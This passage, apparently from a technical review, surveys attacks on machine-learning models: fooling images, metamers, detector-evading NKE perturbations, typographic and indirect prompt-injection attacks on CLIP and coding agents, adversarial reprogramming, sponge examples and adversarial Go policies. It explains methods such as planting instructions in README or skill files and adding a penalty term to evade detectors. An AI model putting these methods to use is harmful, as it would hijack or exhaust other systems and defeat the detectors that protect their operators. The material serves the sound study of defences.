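If an attacker scrambles a handwritten 3 until nobody can read it and the model still labels it "3", the result is not a sensitivity-based example, because the model's answer hasn't changed, nor an invariance-based one, because people have no other label to give. Researchers have made such images in several ways, and the oldest method doesn't start from a 3.

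### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used simulated evolution to breed pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence. They hoped to get recognisable objects. Their search worked like this:

1. Keep an archive of the best picture found so far for every class.
2. Pick a picture from the archive at random and make random changes to it.
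3. Run the result through the network. If it scores higher for some class than the archived picture, it takes that picture's place.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

In one version, every pixel had its own colour values, and the pictures looked like television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position. It combined functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so it tended to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

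Both versions produced pictures that LeNet, a small digit classifier, labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though its confidence exceeded 99% for 45 classes. Patterned pictures reached a median of 88.11% in a quarter as many generations. Nguyen and colleagues called all these pictures "fooling images".

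The patterns shared some features with the objects the network named. The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Once people know the label, they can often see why the network chose it, but Nguyen and colleagues judged that nobody would name the object unprompted.

Their explanation is that a classifier divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes, although real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. The region labelled "starfish" is therefore much larger than the area that contains starfish photographs. A picture deep inside that region can get a very confident label without looking like any photograph. A model that also estimated how likely a picture was to occur could discount such labels.

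Nguyen and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training a new network with fooling images added as an extra class. On ImageNet, the median confidence in newly bred patterned pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, the remedy had no effect, even after 15 rounds, by which point fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The researchers suspect that patterned pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

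Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started with a black picture, set one randomly chosen colour value to a random number, and kept the change if the network's confidence in a chosen class rose. They allowed 50,000 tries per class, or 150,000 against networks they had retrained with an extra "fooling" class.

| Network | Median confidence | Share of picture changed | Median confidence after retraining |
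|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 2.35% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 1.25% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 3.62% | 99.99% |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool. The search succeeded for every class, with pictures that were still more than 96% black.

The last column looks much worse than what Nguyen and colleagues found, and the larger number of tries explains only part of that. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the original evolutionary attack on a retrained AlexNet, its median confidence fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. They had refitted only the network's last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. Refitting the last layer is a weak test of retraining because the features in the earlier layers can't change.

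### Unreadable twins of real photographs

Two physically different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks, meaning different inputs that produce nearly the same numbers inside the network.

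Let h(x) be the list of numbers that one layer computes for a photograph x. The search starts from random noise x′ and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the distance between h(x′) and h(x). Later layers use only this layer's output, so if the two lists match, all later outputs match too, including the label.

About 20 people in each experiment sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognised metamers made from a network's early layers, which closely resemble the photograph. Their accuracy on metamers from the last layers fell to near chance (about 6%) for all ten standard image networks. Many of these pictures look like noise. The researchers found the same with networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sound like noise to people.

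Jacobsen and colleagues used nearly the same search on ResNet-152 in 2018, altering one picture until its class scores almost matched another's. They started from a readable picture and ended with one that was still readable but did not show what the model labeled it as, which is an invariance-based example. Feather and colleagues started from noise and ended with an unreadable image. The method can therefore produce either result, depending on the starting image.

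Other networks usually couldn't recognise late-layer metamers either, and their accuracy on a given set of metamers correlated closely with people's. So the patterns that make a network keep the same label are mostly specific to that network.

### The familiar attack in reverse

Borji proposed in 2022 that unreadable pictures are the mirror image of the familiar adversarial example. In his definition, g is the oracle, and the altered picture x′ must satisfy

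f(x′) = g(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x).

The model still gives the correct original label, but people would now mislabel the image or decline to answer. He named the attack NKE, after the "new kind of adversarial example" in his title. Nobody can compute g, so he replaced the condition on people with a minimum distance, ε_l, which he assumed was large enough to make people fail.

The two attacks look like this side by side, with α as the size of a step:

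| | Familiar attack | NKE attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ ε_l |
| Model's answer | f(x′) ≠ y | f(x′) = y |
| Each step | x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) | x′ − α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) |
| Correction after a step | If x′ is too far from x, pull it in | If x′ is too close to x, push it out |

The plus sign raises the loss for the right label, and the minus sign lowers it, which makes the model more confident in that label. The push outwards enlarges the perturbation. If its L2 length is 8 and the minimum is 12, the attacker multiplies every pixel's change by 1.5. This step appeared only in Borji's 2026 paper. His 2022 formula clipped the picture to stay near the original, as the familiar attack does, so it didn't enforce a minimum.

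Distance is a poor substitute for the oracle here. Photographs of two different cats are far apart in pixel distance, and a classifier that labels both "cat" meets the conditions in the table without making a mistake. In the familiar attack, a small budget is at least good evidence that people's answer hasn't changed, but a large distance is much weaker evidence that it has.

In the 2022 experiments, a small MNIST network kept its label on about 75% of digits after a single step with ε = 0.9, and on more than 99% after five steps. Borji contrasted the first figure with "0% by humans!", but he hadn't tested any humans. In his 2026 paper, he acknowledges that the gap was an assumption.

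Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, published almost the same formula and tried it on a larger scale. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) all classified correctly. They tested four versions of the attack, which moved pixels either by a fixed step or in proportion to the gradient, with or without momentum. Momentum carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, which helps the search get past small bumps in the loss.

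With a perturbation size of 80 out of 255 and 250 steps, Inception v3 kept its label on about 65% to 91% of the pictures, depending on the version. Across all four networks, the range was 43.5% to 94.4%. The attack gets harder as the perturbation grows. At a size of 16, Inception v3 kept nearly every label, but the objects' outlines were still visible.

When Nie and colleagues tested the altered pictures on networks they hadn't attacked, those networks gave the original label less than 5% of the time. This fits the results on metamers. It also counts against their suggestion that the pictures retain the original's semantic information, since only the attacked network could recover it. They describe the pictures as hard for people to classify, but they measured only image similarity and did not test people.

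### What the noise control shows

Borji measured the gap in 2026, using CIFAR-10 pictures that ResNet-18 had classified correctly. He gave the altered pictures to a second network, VGG-11, and to five people. For each altered picture, he also made a control by adding random noise of the same L2 size to the original.

| Minimum L2 distance | ResNet-18, attacked | VGG-11, attacked | VGG-11, random noise | People, attacked | People, random noise |
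|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

At the largest distance, the model gives the original label every time, while people give it 8% of the time. The human figure is one answer out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 25%, but even 25% is far below the model's 100%.

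In the control, people did just as badly with random noise of the same size, so the attack isn't what makes these pictures unreadable. At a distance of 5, they read the attacked pictures somewhat better than the noisy ones, but there were too few answers to tell whether the difference was real.

The attack holds the model's answer in place. In a companion experiment with pictures made to attack a small vision transformer, ResNet-18 was the second network and was also tested on the random-noise controls. Its accuracy on the controls fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, so large changes do affect it. It keeps its label on the attacked pictures because the perturbation contains a pattern that it associates with the class. In an invariance-based example, by contrast, the model fails to respond to a change that matters.

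At large distances, the original picture probably has little effect on which label an attacker can get. Gupta and colleagues could give a black picture almost any ImageNet label, so an attacker could presumably get a model to confidently label a heavily altered frog picture "ship" about as easily as "frog". Someone could test this by starting with the same frog pictures, targeting each of the ten classes, and comparing the success rates. If the rates were about equal, "keeping" the frog label would just mean choosing it as the target.

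VGG-11 is also a poor proxy for people. At the largest distance, it recognised 48.5% of the pictures, while people recognised 8%. On MNIST, the second network still recognised 94% of the altered digits at the largest distance, and Borji describes those digits as broadly recognisable. This seems to conflict with the earlier claim that people would recognise none, although the two papers made their digits with different settings.

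He also used CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to test whether the images were still readable. At the largest distances, its accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. With random noise of equal size, its accuracy on the ImageNet photographs was 61%, so the attack destroyed more of their readable content than noise did. On CIFAR-10, the attack destroyed less than noise did. Nobody has yet checked the ImageNet result with people.

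### Detectors and confidence

A classifier that has to choose one of ten labels can't refuse an unreadable picture, but a separate detector can. Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of flagging inputs unlike the training data, and static with a confident label looks like an obvious case for it. Borji tested three detectors on the CIFAR-10 pictures, each adjusted to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary ones:

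- A confidence detector flags a picture if the model's highest probability is low.
- An energy detector does much the same with the raw class scores, before the model turns them into probabilities.
- A feature-distance detector looks at the network's internal features and flags a picture if they are far from those typical of any class. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. A shift of 1 counts for little in a feature that usually varies by 2, and for a lot in one that usually varies by 0.1.

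The first two flagged none of the attacked pictures. This follows almost directly from the method, because lowering the loss raises the model's confidence in the label, which leaves a confidence detector with less evidence of an attack.

The feature-distance detector flagged every picture, even at a distance of 1, where people still named 88% of them correctly. It also flagged 98% of familiar adversarial examples, so it seems to detect tampering with the features, whether or not people can read the picture. It did much worse on the vision transformer, where it never flagged more than half of the pictures.

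An attacker who knows about the detector can get past it by lowering

L(θ, x′, y) + λ · d(x′),

where d is the feature distance and λ sets how much it counts. With λ at just 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the model kept every label and the perturbation stayed at an L2 size of about 12. The same pictures evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's exact settings. Too large a λ spoils the attack, and at 0.05 the model kept only 77% of its labels.

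One variant of the detector seemed to withstand this attack, but it also flagged 77% of ordinary pictures. Borji had set its threshold on the same pictures he used to fit it. Once he set the threshold on fresh pictures, the attacker evaded this variant too.

He also reports that the model is almost perfectly calibrated on these pictures. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, within groups of answers given with similar confidence. The model was nearly 100% confident and kept the original label every time, so the error was about zero. But this result depends on an oracle that counts the original label as right. If the oracle instead gives unreadable pictures no valid label, every answer is wrong and the error is close to 1, the worst possible.

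### What adversarial training does

Borji ran the attack against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of 45%. At the largest distance, it kept its label on 100% of the images, as did the undefended network. The figure was 99% with JPEG compression and 100% with random resizing. Across the defences, the correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to NKE was about −0.02, and Borji concludes that the two are unrelated.

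The correlation doesn't support that conclusion. Nearly every model failed nearly every time, so resistance varied too little to show a clear relationship with anything. On MNIST, resistance was zero for every model, so the correlation was undefined. A more informative measure would be how many steps it takes to fool each model, or how far the pictures must be from the originals before people stop recognising them.

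Success here also means only that the model kept its label at the required distance. Borji doesn't report whether people could read the pictures made against the adversarially trained network. Those pictures might well be more readable, because Gaziv and colleagues found that such networks are good for finding image changes that people respond to. If lowering the loss on one of these networks produces a clearer frog, the label "frog" is correct and the network has not been fooled.

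The metamers support this possibility. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those from standard ones, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks still weren't fully readable. Among 25 such networks, the correlation between a network's robustness and the readability of its late-layer metamers was 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant.

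The choice of networks limits all these results. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are small, and some of the networks in the ImageNet experiments were a decade old or more when Nie and colleagues and Borji attacked them. The vision transformer in the CIFAR-10 experiments had only 1.8 million parameters. None of the attacked systems could withhold a label, whereas current models that produce text about images can describe an image as noise. These experiments don't show how often they would do so under attack.

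### Whether keeping the label is a mistake

The model's label counts as wrong here only if the oracle is allowed to answer "no valid label". By that standard, any label for random static is also wrong.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that fooling images "inherently lack coherent labels", which seems right. Its conclusion that they therefore can't be part of ordinary supervised training is too strong. Nguyen and colleagues included them in such training under a separate label, which helped on ImageNet.

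The model's confidence is a better reason to call this a mistake. A classifier that must label a picture of static may as well choose "frog", but its confidence shouldn't be 99%. A person or program that uses that confidence to decide which answers to check won't check this one. This criticism applies whether the picture began as a frog, a ship or a blank canvas.

Borji's example of the danger is a self-driving car approaching a green traffic light in the rain. A human driver who could no longer make out the light would slow down. An attacker manipulates the image so that the car keeps labeling the light green with high confidence, although it may have turned red. The danger comes from the light having changed. The car's label is correct, though poorly justified, as long as the light is still green. If the light has turned red, the attacker has made the car label a red light as green, which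 is an ordinary targeted attack with a very visible perturbation.

### Who would use it

Other proposed uses have the same difficulty. Nie and colleagues suggest using such images to create fake targets for an object detector, or to log in to a face-recognition system as an authorised user. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that someone might present noise in place of a face, fingerprint or voice, because people nearby might not realise an attack was under way. They also imagined background patterns on a web page that mislead an image search engine without visitors noticing.

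In each case, the attacker wants the model to give a particular label and prefers that people can't understand the picture. He doesn't care whether the picture started as an example of that label, and requiring a large change doesn't help him, so a fooling image made from a blank canvas would work just as well.

An attacker would also need access to the model. The pictures made by Nie and colleagues almost never worked on another network. Patterned fooling images did somewhat better, with about 17% to 21% of those evolved on AlexNet or GoogLeNet getting the same label from the other network. Gupta and colleagues show that an attacker can make such images without the model's weights if the system reports its confidence scores. They needed about 13,700 tries to reach a median confidence of 95% on ViT-B/16. That many tries would be easy to run on a local copy of the model but conspicuous at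 a login screen.

Nie and colleagues also propose using these pictures for encryption, since they look like noise and only one network can interpret them. But a classifier outputs only one of 1,000 labels, not the hidden picture. That is about 10 bits, or roughly two letters of text.

### A new kind, and how new

The papers from 2022 and 2025 both present their examples as a new type. Borji acknowledges that his are similar in essence to fooling images, but claims that gradient descent produces them more efficiently than evolution does. However, Nguyen and colleagues had also used gradients in the same 2014 paper. They adapted a method others had developed to visualise what networks learn, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise and following the gradient until AlexNet assigned a chosen class 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Nie and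 colleagues cite neither Nguyen's paper nor Borji's, and Borji describes their work as independent.

Unreadable images pass the definition test if "no valid label" is a possible answer. This is because they are neither sensitivity-based examples nor, under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, invariance-based ones. Borji's condition on the oracle is broader, since it also covers a 3 redrawn as a 5.

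These pictures are distinctive because people can't label them but the model does so confidently. That condition doesn't require an original picture, and fooling images already met it in 2014. An NKE example is a fooling image made from a labelled picture and steered towards that picture's label.

The attacker may submit any input, so the action space is new compared with small perturbation budgets. However, Gilmer and colleagues already list this freedom as unconstrained input. The minimum distance only adds a restriction, which the definition needs.

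The method test gives strong evidence against calling these images a new kind of adversarial example. The NKE attack is the familiar algorithm with one sign and one bound reversed, and Borji himself describes it as a targeted attack whose target is the true class. He adds that almost any existing attack could be converted in the same way.

The defence test is undecided until someone checks whether people can read the pictures made against adversarially trained networks. Retraining on fooling images is also inconclusive, since it worked for patterned pictures on ImageNet but failed on MNIST.

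The same cause seems to explain both these pictures and the familiar kind of adversarial example. The arithmetic that turned the cat into a dog can also give a grey picture a high cat score. The simple classifier with 1,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 gives a real cat a score of 0.2. If half the weights are positive, it gives a plain grey picture a score of 0. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight raises that score to 0.5, so a nearly uniform grey square now scores higher than the real cat.

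Salvatore and colleagues propose that a network's classes nearly fill the space of possible pictures, which would connect fooling images to familiar adversarial examples in real, nonlinear networks too. If they are right, fooling images are the contents of those oversized classes, and a familiar adversarial example is a photograph that an attacker has pushed a short way into one. The 25 adversarially trained networks are a reason for some caution, because if both kinds of image had a single cause, we would expect the more robust networks to have clearly more readable metamers.

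## Attacks whose aim is not a wrong label

An attacker can try to disable a translation service by sending it short texts that take thousands of times longer to translate than ordinary ones, even if the translations are correct. Other attackers want to make a model follow their instructions, use it for their own tasks without paying, or beat it at a game. In all these cases the model doesn't work as its owner intends, but it may not give a wrong label.

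We can sometimes stretch the idea of a wrong label to cover an attack with a different aim, for example by treating each move in a game, or the running time, as the model's output. This works much better for some attacks than for others.

### Words in a picture

CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on captioned pictures, learned to read some of the text in them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of CLIP's neurons, the units that each compute a single number, respond to one idea in many forms. OpenAI's announcement of the work describes a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. An attacker can therefore activate the neurons for an object by writing its name.

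When used as a classifier, CLIP is given a list of text labels and picks the one that best fits the picture. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes researchers as saying that when they put a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. An illustration in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" printed over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

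These typographic attacks fit the existing definition. People still see an apple and the model's answer has changed, so the labelled apple is a sensitivity-based example with a visible change, like the toaster patch. Anyone who uses CLIP to sort fruit will call the answer a mistake, although one could defend it because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and the caption of a photograph containing the word "iPod" might well mention an iPod.

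This attack seems to have a different cause from the familiar kind. It exploits the model's ability to read, which is often useful, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a pattern that people can't interpret. Making a model better at reading could make the attack easier, unless the model also learns when the words in a picture are irrelevant.

### Text that a model takes as an order

Many newer models can follow written instructions. When a chatbot looks something up, it receives the user's question and the web page it found as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Because the model was trained to carry out requests, it may also carry out a sentence on the page that is phrased as a request, even though the user only wanted information. An attacker can exploit this by planting such a sentence in material the model will read. This is called indirect prompt injection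 because the attacker never addresses the model directly.

Text in a photograph raises the same problem for a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. A robot controlled by such a model could in principle treat a printed notice in front of its camera as an order from its owner.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, tested hidden instructions on coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run software. They planted an irrelevant puzzle in 90 projects. Thirty had it in the README file that describes the project, thirty in the source code, and thirty in a skill file, which tells the agent how to do a certain type of job. The researchers then counted reasoning tokens, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers.

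| Agent | No puzzle | Puzzle in source code | Puzzle in README | Puzzle in skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 752 | 729 | 795 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 253 | 319 | 622 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 7,269 | 8,716 | 9,175 |

The agents' software passed every test in every condition, so a user who checked only the result would have noticed nothing. All three agents reacted most to skill files, where the reaction is also easiest to excuse because skill files exist to give agents instructions.

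Kumar and colleagues also altered 15 pictures, which raised the number of reasoning tokens 1.5 to 2.7 times in three recent models. But many of their additions were distracting details, such as a new art style or facts in Swahili, so the pictures are weaker evidence that models obey text in images.

We can try to treat an injected order as a wrong label by calling the model's action its label and whatever the user wanted the right answer. The difficulty is that the content of the input no longer determines the right answer. A sentence is an order if the user typed it and only information if it came from a stranger's web page. The oracle therefore has to know the source s of each part of the input x, and an error becomes

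f(x) ≠ o(x, s).

If a model receives an input x without reliable information about its source s, two situations can produce the same input but require different actions, so no model can be right in both. Developers mark which text came from the user, but the model still has to learn to use those marks, and a camera picture of a notice has no mark showing who put it up. This limit doesn't apply to small perturbations, because an image that still shows a cat has the same correct label whoever sent it. The difference is good evidence that the two kinds of attack have separate causes.

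### Making a model work for someone else

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made ImageNet classifiers do jobs that nobody had trained them for, simply by putting the same coloured frame around every input. One of these jobs was to count the white squares in a small picture x̃, which had between one and ten of them. The attack needs access to the network's weights and works like this:

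1. Assign an ImageNet label to every possible answer. The labels can be arbitrary, so three squares might be "white shark" and ten "ostrich".
2. Put x̃, which is 36 pixels wide, in the centre of a picture 299 pixels wide, and fill the rest with

   frame = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a list of adjustable numbers, and M is a mask that is 0 in the centre and 1 elsewhere. ⊙ multiplies each number in W by its counterpart in M, and tanh keeps the results between −1 and 1, the range of the network's inputs.
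3. Compute the loss −log p(assigned label | framed picture) + λ‖W‖², and adjust W to lower it. The second term discourages large values of W.
4. Repeat with many pictures, using the same W for all of them.

Once the frame is finished, the attacker adds it to any new picture and reads the number of squares from the label. With the Inception V3 network, this gave the right count for 99.9% of 100,000 pictures. Separate frames made the same network classify MNIST digits with 97.5% accuracy and CIFAR-10 photographs with 69.1%. Accuracy was almost as high on digits with shuffled pixels (97.1%), so what the network learned about how real objects look can't fully explain the result.

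Each framed picture does get a wrong label, since nobody sees a shark in three squares. But wrong labels alone are useless to this attacker. If the network called every picture an ostrich, it would be wrong every time, and he would still not know how many squares there were. He needs the labels to change with the right answers to his own task, g:

h(f(x̃ with its frame)) = g(x̃) for most x̃,

where h translates ImageNet labels back into numbers of squares. Success is therefore a property of a whole set of inputs, and no single picture can show it. A targeted attack could also produce "white shark" for three squares, but the attacker would first have to count the squares himself.

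Reprogramming needs a nonlinear network, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, so the linear arithmetic behind the familiar kind of adversarial example doesn't explain it. Suppose that in the simple cat-and-dog classifier with 1,000 weights, the frame covers 900 pixels and the attacker's picture covers the other 100. The score is the sum of what the frame and the picture each add. The frame adds the same amount every time, so it can push every picture towards "cat", but it can't change how the classifier weighs the picture's 100 pixels. In a nonlinear network, the frame can change how the network processes the picture.

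The two attacks may still have something in common. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes an analysis in which the success of reprogramming depends on the average gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. This average grows with the number of inputs and with how well the gradients for different inputs align. More inputs also help the familiar attack.

Adversarial training made almost no difference. After reprogramming, an adversarially trained Inception V3 classified digits with 97.52% accuracy, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary one. This is weaker evidence for a new kind of adversarial example than it seems, because adversarial training was designed to defend against small changes, while the frame covers nearly the whole picture and can be as strong as the attacker likes.

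Training on real images matters more. With random weights, five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on digits, though one reached 93%. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) says that when and why reprogramming works is "largely a mystery". The attack also works on text, where adding a small number to each input is impossible. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) replaces the frame with a learned transformation of the symbols.

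General-purpose language models have made it less clear what counts as repurposing. Someone who wants a shop's chatbot to do his homework can often just ask, and its answers may all be correct. Elsayed and colleagues list theft of computing resources and uses that violate a provider's ethical principles among the possible harms of repurposing. Both depend on what the owner allows, which nobody can determine from the model's inputs and outputs.

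### Making a model work harder

Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference between the average and the worst case the energy gap, and presents inputs designed to exploit it. The paper gives two main reasons for the gap. First, a language model processes its input and output token by token, and unfamiliar text produces more tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but with one typing error it takes seven. Second, some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy.

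The black-box attack for finding sponge examples starts with a pool of random texts and measures how much time or energy the model uses on each. It keeps the tenth that use the most, combines parts of them, changes some words at random and measures again. A white-box version instead estimates energy use from the network's internal values. An English-to-German translation model used an average of 8.6 joules on natural inputs of size 15, 13.3 on random ones and 238.7 on sponge examples, about 28 times as much as on natural text.

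In one test, a 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from about a millisecond to as much as six seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much smaller. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports that simpler attacks on them, based on uniform surfaces, work about as well as the earlier ones and take a fraction of the time to prepare.

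The gap is much wider for reasoning models, because the model's own output determines how many reasoning tokens it uses. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, models answered factual questions using a document in which the attacker had planted a puzzle. On one set of 100 questions, the puzzle increased the reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from about 160 per question to 7,440, about 46 times as many. o1 answered every question correctly with and without the puzzle. GPT-5 used about 20 times as many tokens, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 99%.

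Accuracy was less stable on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. On invented murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5's rose from 58% to 66%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because there were only about 50 questions of each type.

Puzzles that people find easier can waste more of a model's effort than harder ones. A simple Sudoku took three models an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when they can check and correct many small steps.

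Newer models haven't become more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. However, these totals include tokens the models would have written without the attack, and a newer model may write more of those.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural questions that lead to very long reasoning. The attackers they studied are users of the service who pay a flat fee or nothing. Reasoning models wrote an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens in response to the questions, and across all ten models tested, the total output was six to seven times as long as for ordinary questions.

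In a simulation where 10% of the requests were malicious, those requests took up 64.3% of the computing time, about 16 times as much per request as ordinary ones. The simulation already limited every response to about 32,000 tokens, so a generous limit isn't enough defence.

If we count running time as the model's output, we need an oracle for the right running time. For the attack by Kumar and colleagues, the same question with a clean document provides one, because it shows how much effort is normal. The corrupted-instance definition likewise takes the right answer from the original. Such a comparison is impossible for the questions written by Liu and colleagues, which have no clean version. A question that takes 19,000 tokens may just be hard, and reasoning models are meant to answer hard questions. The harm then comes from who asks it, how often and at what price.

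If the model gives the same answer for the original and altered inputs, and that answer is correct for both, the model has not failed under any definition based on labels. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes sponge examples as inputs that increase energy use while keeping the predicted class, and applies this attack to spiking neural networks.

The original attack didn't require this. Its search started from random text and rewarded inputs only for the time or energy they took to process. Azure's translation service sometimes turned 50 characters into thousands, which can hardly have been good translations, although it reported more than 90% confidence in them. Some sponge examples therefore also cause wrong answers, though this isn't necessary for the attack to work.

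The method is fairly conventional. Shumailov and colleagues used the usual gradient approach to attack image classifiers, but maximised activity inside the network instead of the loss. Measuring the result is harder than in the familiar attack, because each test takes longer as the attack improves. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, gives this as one reason why black-box searches can be very slow.

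The energy gap clearly has a different cause from wrong labels. A network that does exactly the same computation for every input has no energy gap, even if small perturbations easily change its labels, and a network with perfect labels can still have a large gap.

The defences differ accordingly. Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the computation that any input can use, although this may cut off long legitimate requests. Kumar and colleagues had a model paraphrase the document before passing it to the reasoning model. On one set of questions, the attack made the reasoning model use about six times as many reasoning tokens as normal. With paraphrasing, it used at most 1.5 times as many, but accuracy was 40% to 50%, compared with 60% with neither the attack nor paraphrasing.

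### Beating a stronger player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores how the game might continue. The steps in this search are called visits, and more visits mean a more thorough search.

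Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since it had to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, which requires access to run the network but not to see its weights. In the games, the adversary could only make legal moves.

The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. They then blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level well above the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above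 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo, but it plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues consider it an attack because of this weakness, since a program that beat everyone would just be a better player.

Labels could describe this attack if each position is treated as an input and each move as the model's answer. The decisive blunder is then a wrong answer, and the position is an adversarial input with no original. This works for the ring, because an amateur can see the danger. In most positions, though, nobody knows the best move, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Anyone who loses a winnable game has also made at least one wrong move, so this definition would count ordinary defeats by better players as attacks. The three-way comparison excludes those defeats, but it describes how players compare, which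 is not a property of any single input.

The attacker also has to reach the position he wants by playing against an opponent who answers every move, rather than submitting it directly. He can't know the replies in advance, so he needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing a move in any situation.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) note that Go has no obvious counterpart to the budget ε, and they use three other standards. A robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, adversaries that beat it should take a lot of compute to train, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. They tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table shows how often these adversaries won when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

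| Defence | How it works | Wins for a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | KataGo's developers start a small share of its practice games from ring positions | 56% |
| Repeated adversarial training | An adversary and a defender train against each other in turn for nine rounds | 42% |
| Different network design | A vision transformer replaces the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches | 78% |

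After nine rounds, the defender needed only a little search to beat almost every earlier adversary. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the defence made some attacks harder. Most of the successful new adversaries still captured rings, with variations that people hardly notice.

This pattern resembles adversarial training on images, where a defence against one attack often fails against another. KataGo's developer had suspected that convolutional networks judge the safety of a group from local patterns, which might fail for a large ring. But the transformer failed as well, so Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses. If so, the failure is closer to a classifier's failure on objects in unusual poses than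 to its failure on invisible perturbations. A human can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Whether they should share the name

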